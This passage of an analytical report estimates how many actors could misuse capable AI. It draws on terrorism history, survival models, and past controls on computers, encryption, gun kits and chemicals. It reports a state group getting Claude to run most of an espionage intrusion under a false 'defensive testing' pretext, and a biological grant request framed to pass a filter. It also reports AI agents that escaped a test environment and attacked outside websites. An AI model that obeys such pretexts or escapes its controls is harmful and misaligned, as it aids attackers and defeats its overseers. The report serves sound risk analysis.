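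The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. Anyone who can train a large model can also rent a server. The number of actors in the rental row grows mainly because AI assistance should let more people use the chips. Kumar and Manning use an estimate that the number of chips grows by only about 35% a year, which would less than double it by the end of 2028.

The number of actors in each row of the table changes fairly slowly, but the number who can obtain a particular ability grows much faster as that ability moves down the table. While the ability requires a new training run above 10^26 FLOP, about ten actors can obtain it, and falling costs might triple that number in two years. If one of them publishes the weights, hundreds of thousands of people can rent a machine to run the model the same week. Once a model small enough for a gaming card has the ability, millions of people already own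 the hardware to run it.

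## How many of those actors would cause great harm?

Very few of the millions of people who could run a capable model want to kill anyone, and fewer still would try to kill thousands. Serious attempts at mass killing with advanced technology are so rare that a single case can change any estimate of how many to expect.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any other known private group to having both the will and the means to cause great harm. By the mid-1990s it had tens of thousands of followers in Japan and Russia, science graduates in senior posts, and assets worth, by most accounts, hundreds of millions of dollars. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming.

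The sect's biological weapons failed. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, and geneticists later matched the bacteria to a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. But the sect also made the nerve agent sarin, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, when thousands more needed treatment.

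Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former senior members of the sect for a 2011 report from the Center for a New American Security. They concluded that the sect lacked hands-on knowledge, which is hard to get from documents, and that its rigid hierarchy helped start the weapons projects but then held them back. A good AI adviser might have caught some of the sect's mistakes, such as the choice of strain, but could not have done the laboratory work.

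In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence could not by itself settle where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had much better skills and materials than Aum, but probably wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible, since some of the letters included an instruction to take penicillin.

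Terrorism datasets contain few biological attacks. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022) searched the Global Terrorism Database, which lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, and found 33 with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. Those attacks killed nine people and injured 806. Most of the injured fell ill in 1984, when followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella. The count is a minimum, because it leaves out plots that police stopped early and attempts that nobody noticed.

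### Sotos's model

To turn the number of capable people into a forecast, Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, supposes that E actors each control some means of ending civilisation. Each uses it in any given year with the same small, independent probability P, and the first use ends civilisation. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is then

(1 − P)^(E × y)

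The median survival time, at which this chance falls to one half, is about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

Sotos puts E at about two for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, he searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The articles listed about 1.56 million names as authors, and about 180,000 of those names were on at least five articles. He treats these people as a pool that a future discovery could make dangerous, and says far fewer engineer organisms today. The table applies his formula to three values of E.

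| Capable actors (E) | Median survival if P is 1 in a billion | If P is 1 in 10 million | If P is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69,000 years | 690 years | 69 years |
| 180,000 | 3,900 years | 39 years | 4 years |
| 1.56 million | 440 years | 4 years | 5 months |

Nobody has measured P, but the anthrax letters allow a crude estimate. If 180,000 people had the necessary skills throughout the 25 years since 2001, one attacker in 4.5 million person-years gives a rate of about 2 in 10 million a year. With only one case, the true rate could be about 40 times lower or six times higher. Probably fewer than 180,000 people had the skills, which would make the rate per capable person higher. But this rate covers any deliberate attack, and the anthrax letters killed five people. The rate for attacks that could end civilisation must be much lower, and we have no cases to estimate it from.

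The model also makes the harsh assumption that the weapon never fails once someone uses it. Sotos excludes from E anyone whose attack defences would stop, so better vaccines or faster detection would reduce E. He also describes an earlier model by Cooper in which an attack kills about half the population instead of ending civilisation. Cooper gave each of 10 billion people a one-in-10-million chance per year of releasing such an agent, and found that humanity lasted 8,000 years on average before extinction. But those assumptions imply about 1,000 attacks in the first year, so humanity presumably lasts that long because the few survivors include hardly any attackers.

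### How much depends on the tail

Very different populations can have the same average P. If 100,000 people each have a one-in-10-million chance of attacking in a year, the chance of an attack that year is about 1%. It is also 1% if one of them has a 1% chance and the rest would never attack. A survey of 1,000 people from the second group would almost certainly miss the one who might attack. Sotos gives the extreme case of someone who acquires the skill specifically to end civilisation. That person's P is 1, so everyone else's restraint would not prevent an attack.

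Uncertainty about P has a different effect. It can make a forecast from a single best guess at P far too confident. Suppose P is the same for all 100,000 people and is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 10 billion. An attack within a century is nearly certain in the first case and has a 0.1% chance in the second, so the overall chance is about 50%. Putting the average of the two values into the formula gives 99%.

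The number of deaths per attack also has a long tail. Clauset and Woodard (2013) studied 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007 and found that, among the larger ones, an attack ten times as deadly was roughly 25 times as rare. They estimated that the chance of at least one attack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001 over the whole period was 11% to 35%, depending on the statistical model. The 11 September attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, were therefore not far outside the pattern of smaller attacks.

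If the same pattern held for much larger attacks, one that killed 3 million people would be about 16,000 times as rare as one that killed 3,000. Large attacks would then add little to the expected number of deaths, because each tenfold increase in size would contribute only 40% as many deaths as the one before. But if an attack ten times as deadly were only five times as rare, each tenfold increase would contribute twice as many deaths as the one before, and nearly all the expected deaths would come from the largest possible attacks. The data come overwhelmingly from attacks with guns and bombs, which do not spread from person to person or copy themselves, so they are a weak guide to which pattern would apply to a pathogen or software.

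### Strong actors and numerous ones

Sotos gives every actor the same P. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson let actors differ in power (roughly their money, skill and equipment) in *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* (2020). They assume that power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. In their model, an actor must succeed at all N steps of a biological attack. The chance of succeeding at each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for the weakest actors to near certainty for the strongest.

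They found that when an attack takes many steps, a powerful actor is the likely culprit, even though there are far more weak ones. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest step limits who succeeds more than any other.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that a weak actor passes each step 30% of the time and a strong one 90%. The expected number of successes by weak actors for each success by a strong one is

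1,000 × (0.3 / 0.9)^N

In a three-step attack, weak actors as a group succeed 37 times as often as strong ones. The two groups are about level at six steps, and at ten steps strong actors succeed almost 60 times as often. If AI raised a weak actor's chance at each step from 30% to 60%, weak actors would succeed 17 times as often as strong ones in the ten-step attack. If AI helped with only one or two of those steps, strong actors would still succeed more often.

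Sandberg and Nelson's model addresses who would be responsible for a successful attack, not how often attacks happen, and its answer would change if strong actors were less willing to attack. History suggests that some have been willing. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes how Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and how the Soviet Union developed more virulent agents that were harder to treat. The paper found no evidence that any state had directly tried to build a biological weapon that could threaten humanity's existence, but it warns that deterrence could give an unstable state a reason to do so.

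### Does skill still go with restraint?

Sceptics argue that few people are both able and willing to cause great harm. A biologist needs years of work among colleagues to become dangerous, and by then has a career to lose. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports on discussions with Swiss scientists from more than 30 academic institutes. Only one had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. Most thought the risk was very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. Participants pointed out that the tools had been available for years and that research had been misused on a large scale only once, in the anthrax letters.

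Experts' restraint comes partly from their training, which AI lets people skip. Suppose, as Bostrom suggests, that one person in a million cannot be deterred. At that rate, the expected number of such people among 100,000 experts with a dangerous ability would be 0.1, or 0.01 if their careers and colleagues made them ten times less likely to be dangerous. If AI gave the same ability to 10 million ordinary people, the expected number would be 10. The number of capable people would have grown 100-fold, but the expected number of dangerous ones would have grown 1,000-fold.

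Some evidence for this comes from hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100 on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential effects. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, when more low- and mid-skill users were asking for help with live operations.

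The sample is not representative because the team chose accounts with enough detail to classify. Better detection may also explain part of the rise. Claude itself graded the users' skill. The scores also partly reflect potential harm, and few of these accounts did anything close to the most dangerous work. Only 54 used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

There is much less evidence that AI weakens the link in biology, since the laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats the idea that amateur biology will equip terrorists as one of several "myths" about the field. The sceptics' argument is therefore still strong for biology, though it has become much weaker for hacking.

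### AI in espionage and crime

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, and it described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The hackers got Claude to help by telling it that the work was defensive testing for a security company, then used it against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

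Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation. The hackers had connected it to ordinary open-source hacking tools. Guru and colleagues describe how it broke into a web server, collected passwords and keys, and used them to move through the victim's systems. People chose the targets and directed the final copying of data. The group got into government and critical infrastructure networks in several countries. It reportedly stole information, and there was no sign that it tried to injure anyone.

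A year later, attackers were doing similar work with a model that anyone can download. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a report by the security company CrowdStrike on Vapor Panda, an espionage group linked to China. Over 11 days from 17 October 2026, the group attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and US defence firms, in at least 14 countries. It used ARTEX, a free program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides the work among several agents. ARTEX ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

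A person gave instructions in Chinese at key points, and the agents did the rest. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said hackers working by hand typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Those tokens would cost about $17 at the price AISI calculated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, or at most about $77 after DeepSeek's price rise.

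In its report, CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor. The company told the news site CyberScoop that the attackers had compromised about 140 organisations, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence. The known harm was again espionage.

Much smaller actors were using the same tool before Vapor Panda's campaign. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that extortion gangs have used it since late August. It also reports that CrowdStrike thinks a single person in China was probably behind a campaign against South Korean financial companies, and CrowdStrike says that attacker stole data. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate.

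Price still affects which models attackers choose. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had found no incident involving Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. The firm also found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. For now, AI seems to have done more to increase attacks by existing hackers than to create new mass murderers.

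### AI in weapons work

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes cases closer to mass violence. In one, a group in northern Yemen that already had hardware and expertise used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The group was also working on a missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

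The same publication describes five cases of research that could support biological weapons. All of the users were working scientists. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, gives the details:

- A grant application proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work had links to a military research institute, and Anthropic's filter blocked the request.
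- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters kept the researcher on weaker models, and Anthropic judged that they gave only limited help.
- A customer of an anonymous reseller used Claude to write an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter did not stop this, because the application presented the work as a way to weaken the viruses.
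- Two researchers used Claude in designing or modifying toxins, largely for medical purposes by their own account.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator behind the chikungunya request later regained access under new identities. Nobody has reported any harm from the five projects. Anthropic said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. All of this research has legitimate uses.

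These cases are therefore weak evidence that AI is giving amateurs who want to kill people the means to do it. They fit Sandberg and Nelson's account better, since the people closest to dangerous biology were trained scientists, several of whom had state support. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of use linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them civilian.

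Nobody appears to have carried out a mass-casualty terrorist attack with substantial help from AI. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, still treats such an attack as a future event. But capable models have existed for only a few years, and many attacks take months or longer to prepare. Anthropic could find these users only because Claude runs on Anthropic's systems. CBS News points out that it is much harder to see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines, so the recorded cases are a minimum.

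### Careless actors

For loss of control, the relevant actors are all those who run a capable agent with poor safeguards, and they probably far outnumber those who want to cause a disaster. Sotos includes ineptitude and unsafe design in P, but he counts only actors who control a means of ending civilisation. A careless person may not know that their agent could do that.

Accidents could easily matter as much as attacks. As an invented example, suppose a million people run capable agents, and one in a million is malicious while one in ten is careless. That makes one malicious operator and 100,000 careless ones. If the malicious operator has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year and each careless operator has a one-in-a-million chance, the careless operators together add about as much risk as the malicious one.

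Biology offers a precedent. Sotos notes that a virus preserved in a laboratory caused the 1977 flu pandemic, which probably began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. The pandemic killed far more people than the nine deaths in the count of biological terrorism.

Careful organisations have already lost control of AI agents. OpenAI's staff did not intend the attack on Hugging Face, and Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic's models also evaded controls and attacked outside websites in 2026. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to break into other organisations. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they happened at organisations with security staff and detailed logs. Someone running a similar agent from a rented server might never notice that they had lost control of it.

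Most careless operators still could not cause a catastrophe. An agent that sorts one person's email can do less damage than one that controls a power company's software, and an escaped agent would need money and computing power to keep running. A better count would cover people who give a capable agent wide permissions and do not monitor it, but nobody has made one.

Accidents are also less independent than the simple formula assumes, because many people run the same few models. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a popular model has a flaw that leads to disaster once 100,000 people use it. The risk of disaster from that flaw is about 1%, whether 100,000 or a million people use the model. Fixing the flaw before release would protect all of them, including those who take no precautions. There is no comparable fix for malicious users, because they can retrain a downloaded model to do what they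 want.

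## What happened when earlier dangerous technologies could be copied or bought off the shelf?

The US government has tried several times to control a technology that was becoming cheap or easy to copy. In the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers and strong encryption software, and since 2022 it has regulated kits for making guns at home. Unlike computers and gun kits, which somebody has to manufacture and sell, encryption programs and printable gun designs are files that anyone can copy.

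### Fast computers

Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. Export controls on them were fairly simple before the 1990s, because only a few supercomputers existed and American firms made almost all of them (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). The Commerce Department rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export any machine rated above a set limit.

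From 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan faced no limit, while Iran, Iraq and North Korea could buy essentially nothing. The dispute was mostly about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The 1992 and 1994 limits in the table predate the tiers.

| Date | Limit for countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
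| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The export limit on computer performance doubled about once a year for a decade because officials based it on the computers the industry was about to sell. In August 2000, they expected computers with eight processors, rated at 26,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. If they had kept the 1996 civilian limit, sellers would have needed licences to ship many ordinary desktop PCs to China by 2004, when most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

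Buyers could also link many small machines into a cluster. In *Export Controls* (2000), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the control system ineffective for this reason. People had already used readily available parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. GAO also criticised MTOPS as a measure because it depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast data moved through the machine, so actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

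But clusters were an imperfect substitute. Staff at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because people had to schedule the work by hand without a vendor's software. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster could not match a single fast computer.

GAO objected when the government raised the export limit on computer speed to 190,000 MTOPS. The White House had told Congress that ten named companies would soon sell machines that fast. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO found that only one of them did, and argued that the higher limit would let countries buy what they had struggled to build. The Defense Department could meet 98% of its computing needs with machines at or below the new limit, so little of military value remained above it.

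Both criticisms can be true, because the controls could not keep a country from getting a lot of computing power but could make it settle for a less convenient kind, and probably did for some years. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that third-tier countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from unrestricted foreign sellers, since subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar rules. In a 1995 study, Stanford University researchers had told the government that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, but GAO found no empirical evidence supporting that claim.

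Enforcement depended heavily on the sellers. The 1996 change cut computer export licences from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military. Several misjudged the buyer or ignored the rules. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 17 computers illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the government before each sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* counted 938 such proposed exports. The law also required inspections after delivery, but by January 2002 more than 700 were still outstanding in China, whose government decided when inspectors could visit.

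Computer makers complained that export licensing created paperwork and lost them sales. It did create paperwork, but by 2001 the lost sales were probably small. That year the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, and Japan, the other leading exporter, sold none to China, Russia or India.

The benefit to security is harder to judge. The Energy Department concluded in 1998 that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. But the researchers who advised the government that year could not find out which countries were able to use such computers for which weapons. They asked the US security agencies and received few answers.

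### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

In the early 1990s the US government classified encryption software as a munition. Americans could use any encryption at home, but exporting strong encryption required a State Department licence. Officials readily approved products limited to 40-bit keys, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message protected by the 40-bit version after his computers searched for the key for eight days.

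By then, software cost almost nothing to copy. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a strong encryption program for email, and gave it away. It quickly spread abroad through the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version to make a legal copy there.

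Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court in 1995. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government had told him he needed a licence to publish it. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one, that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did. The case added to the pressure for change but did not settle the law.

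The government had already begun to loosen its export controls on encryption. In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient one. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In January 2000 Commerce let companies sell encryption of any strength to most foreign buyers after a single technical review. Anyone who published source code online only had to notify the government.

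The controls delayed strong encryption for ordinary people outside the United States, who used whatever encryption came with their browser. The controls did much less to stop foreign governments or criminals, who could get PGP or buy encryption products from another country. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries other than the United States. Spy agencies may well have gained several years of easier eavesdropping, but they have not published evidence that would let outsiders weigh this benefit against the controls' drawbacks.

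The export restrictions on encryption were still weakening security in 2015, 15 years after the government lifted them. Many web servers had kept accepting the weak export keys so that old browsers could connect, and their operators forgot that this option was still on. That year researchers described an attack called FREAK, in which someone intercepting a connection could trick a vulnerable browser and a server into using an old 512-bit export key. (This type of key needs far more bits than some other types for the same strength.) Breaking one took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Around a third of encrypted websites were open to the attack at first, including the National Security Agency's public site, and Americans were as exposed as anyone else. A related attack, Logjam, followed within months and affected about 8% of the million most popular sites.

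### Homemade guns

Americans may generally make a gun for their own use without a serial number. Federal law puts most duties on licensed manufacturers and dealers, who must mark each gun, keep records and run background checks. These duties attach to the frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. Companies found they could sell a nearly finished receiver, with the other parts and tools, without taking any of these steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had not previously counted such parts as firearms.

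People can now make a gun with less skill and cheaper equipment than before. With common tools, a buyer can turn the "Buy Build Shoot" kit into a working pistol in about 20 minutes, according to The Washington Times (2025). Police call these weapons ghost guns because they usually cannot trace them.

Anyone with a 3D printer can also bypass the kit sellers. In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed published the design files for a mostly plastic pistol, the Liberator. Within days the State Department ordered the group to remove them, citing the same arms export rules it had once applied to encryption. People had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies stayed online through years of lawsuits. In 2021 investigators in Wisconsin seized a working printed pistol that did not set off an airport-grade metal detector, the first documented case, according to ATF's *Privately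 Made Firearms*. The maker, a convicted felon, had been selling homemade guns from his basement.

An ATF rule that took effect in August 2022 applies to gun kits. A kit that a buyer can readily turn into a gun now counts as a firearm, so the seller needs a licence and has to add a serial number and check the buyer's background. A dealer who takes in an unmarked homemade gun has to mark it within seven days. The rule leaves out raw materials, and people can still make unmarked guns for themselves, so it gave kit sellers the same duties as other gun sellers but reached few people who print a gun at home. For a law-abiding hobbyist the main burden is a background check, while sellers have to pay for licensing, marking and records. Critics call the marking requirements onerous and say serial numbers matter less to investigations than ATF claims.

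Manufacturers and gunsmiths sued before the rule took effect, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people name objects like weapons for their intended use, so the word "weapon" can include an unfinished one whose purpose is obvious. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that something a buyer can convert into a receiver is not yet a receiver. The majority decided only that the law covers at least some kits, and Howe noted in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on "ghost guns"* that this left room for challenges over particular products.

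In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that ATF's ghost gun rule violated the Second Amendment because Americans had made guns at home since colonial times, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*. The judge permanently barred ATF from enforcing parts of the rule against Defense Distributed and current or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). Because the order covers people who join later, it could exempt many buyers.

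### Did the kit rule work?

Between 2017 and 2021, the number of homemade guns that police recovered and reported to ATF rose from 1,629 a year to 19,273. The Trace (2025), a news site that covers gun violence, reports that people had built the vast majority from kits. At first sight the count merely levelled off after the rule, from 27,232 in 2022 to 27,490 in 2023. But it includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously. Subtracting them gives a different picture:

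| Year | All homemade guns and devices | Conversion devices | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The remainder fell by 11% in 2023, the rule's first full year. Police were getting better at recognising and reporting homemade guns, so the true fall may have been larger. ATF received 5% more trace requests overall that year, so the fall was not part of a general decline in tracing.

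Local figures show steeper falls. Baltimore police recovered a dozen ghost guns in 2018, more than 500 in 2022 and 309 in 2024, according to ABC News (2025). Times of San Diego (2025) reported that recoveries in San Diego County fell 39% between 2023 and 2024. The gun control group Everytown found that recoveries of guns made from kits by Polymer80, a leading manufacturer, fell 43% between 2022 and 2024.

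The federal rule does not explain the whole decline. At least 17 states passed their own laws, and several cities and states sued the kit makers. The Trace (2024) found that recoveries in California began falling in 2022, although the federal rule was in force for only the last four months of that year. By 2023 they were more than 23% below their 2021 peak, a much steeper drop than for other crime guns. San Diego officials credit a local ban and lawsuits. But all of these measures targeted kit sales, so the decline is fairly good evidence that restricting sellers reduced the supply.

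Some gun makers turned to printing instead. In 20 cities with five years of records, police recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to Everytown figures reported by Michigan Public (2025). But the 2024 total was only about equal to the number of ghost guns of every kind recovered that year in Baltimore alone. So far printing has replaced only a small part of the lost kit trade. It may replace more as printers improve, and the 2022 rule does little to stop that.

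### Copied files and controlled sellers

Once PGP and the Liberator files were public, the government could at most slow their spread. It had more success controlling goods that came from a limited number of sellers and that buyers could not easily make themselves. That advantage shrank when ordinary computers reached the export limits, and it could shrink again if printing a gun becomes as easy as assembling a kit.

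Published model weights are like encryption code because people can copy them freely and a developer in another country can release them. But the largest models need a cluster that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so chip makers and rental companies could screen customers, as computer makers did in the 1990s. This would work only while ordinary machines cannot run those models. A model that fits on a gaming card is closer to a printable gun, because millions of people already own the hardware to run it.

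## What happened when dangerous materials and biological tools became widely available?

Regulators could reach the companies that sold gun kits far more easily than the people who bought them. Governments have also focused on sellers, on a larger scale, to control chemicals used in homemade bombs, a cold medicine used to make methamphetamine, and DNA made to order. Nearly all buyers of these products are harmless, and the seller does most of the checking.

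### Chemicals for homemade explosives

Explosives precursors are ordinary chemicals that people can misuse to make bombs. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) lists weak versions in nail polish remover, shampoo and printer ink, while factories use stronger ones to treat metal and make medicines.

The EU adopted its first common rules on explosives precursors in 2013 and applied them from September 2014. The rules set a concentration limit for each of seven chemicals. Anyone could still buy a product below the limit. Shops could sell stronger products to the public only if the country had chosen to issue licences or, for some of the chemicals, to let shops register the buyer. Businesses that needed the stronger products could still buy them. Sellers also had to report suspicious purchases, including those of a second group of chemicals that stayed on open sale.

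Reports from shops can lead police to weapons. In April 2015 staff at a hardware shop near Frankfurt told police about a couple who had bought an unusual amount of a restricted chemical under a false name. Police found a pipe bomb at their home, and the authorities cancelled a cycling race the next day. A court later convicted the man of weapons and explosives offences but could not establish that he had planned an attack.

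In its overall assessment in 2018, however, the Commission found that the rules had achieved some results but that attackers could still get the chemicals. Many firms in the supply chain did not know their duties, and some national authorities enforced the rules poorly. Each country chose its own mix of bans, licences and registers, which left gaps in security and made it harder for honest firms to trade across borders. The Commission estimated that attacks with explosives cost the EU €779 million in 2015 and €586 million in 2016.

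That assessment is weak evidence of how much the rules helped. The number of attacks with explosives had begun to rise around 2012, before the rules applied, and nobody can count the attackers who gave up because they could not get the chemicals. The Commission also withheld details of individual cases for security reasons. Some of its statistics look wrong. For example, it states that every attack with explosives since 2000 killed at least one person, but its own list of examples includes the Parsons Green bomb of 2017, which killed nobody.

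In 2019 the EU replaced the rules with a new regulation that ended registration, restricted two more chemicals, and set a second, higher limit above which members of the public cannot buy even with a licence. Online marketplaces now have duties too. A seller must check that a business customer is really a business, keep a record of the sale for 18 months, and report anything suspicious within 24 hours.

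The check on business customers addresses a serious gap. Before he bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011, Anders Breivik registered a farm, which gave him an ordinary reason to buy fertiliser. Reports from sellers also help only if somebody acts on them. Norwegian customs had passed Breivik's name to the security service after he bought from a chemical supplier abroad, but the service did not follow it up.

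EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* gives 1 February 2021 as the date the new rules began to apply, and 2 February 2026 as a deadline under Article 21, which covers their evaluation. A Commission report on the regulation, also published by EU Monitor, lists attacks with homemade explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, Parsons Green and Lyon. All five happened between 2015 and 2019, before the new rules applied, so they are evidence against the 2013 rules but don't show whether the stricter ones work.

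### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that can also be used to make methamphetamine. In the early 2000s, thousands of Americans were making methamphetamine at home from pseudoephedrine they had bought in pharmacies. Police recorded about 24,000 methamphetamine laboratories, dump sites and similar finds in 2004.

Oklahoma moved the medicine behind the pharmacy counter that year, and other states followed. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which became law in March 2006, did the same nationwide. Customers must show identification, sign a logbook and stay within daily and monthly limits. Sellers must train their staff, certify to the Drug Enforcement Administration that they have done so, and keep the logbook for two years.

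Police finds fell to about 7,000 in 2007 but climbed back to about 15,000 in 2010. Producers had switched to smaller batches and recruited groups of people who each bought up to the limit at several shops. A pharmacy's paper logbook could not show what a customer had bought elsewhere. Many states then linked the logbooks electronically so that the system could block a sale over the limit at the till, but this did not stop people who used false names or sent friends.

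Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription. Finds in Oregon fell by more than 90% from their peak, but they also fell steeply in other western states without this rule, so the rule can explain only part of the drop.

The supply of methamphetamine recovered even though home production did not. Mexican criminal groups, which already made much of the drug, took over most of the American market. When Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine too, they switched to other starting chemicals and produced on an industrial scale. By 2019 police in the United States were finding fewer than 1,000 laboratories a year, partly because imported methamphetamine had become so cheap and pure that there was little reason to make it at home. Deaths from overdoses involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants rose from under 3,000 in 2012 to more than 32,000 in 2021, though many of these deaths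 also involved opioids.

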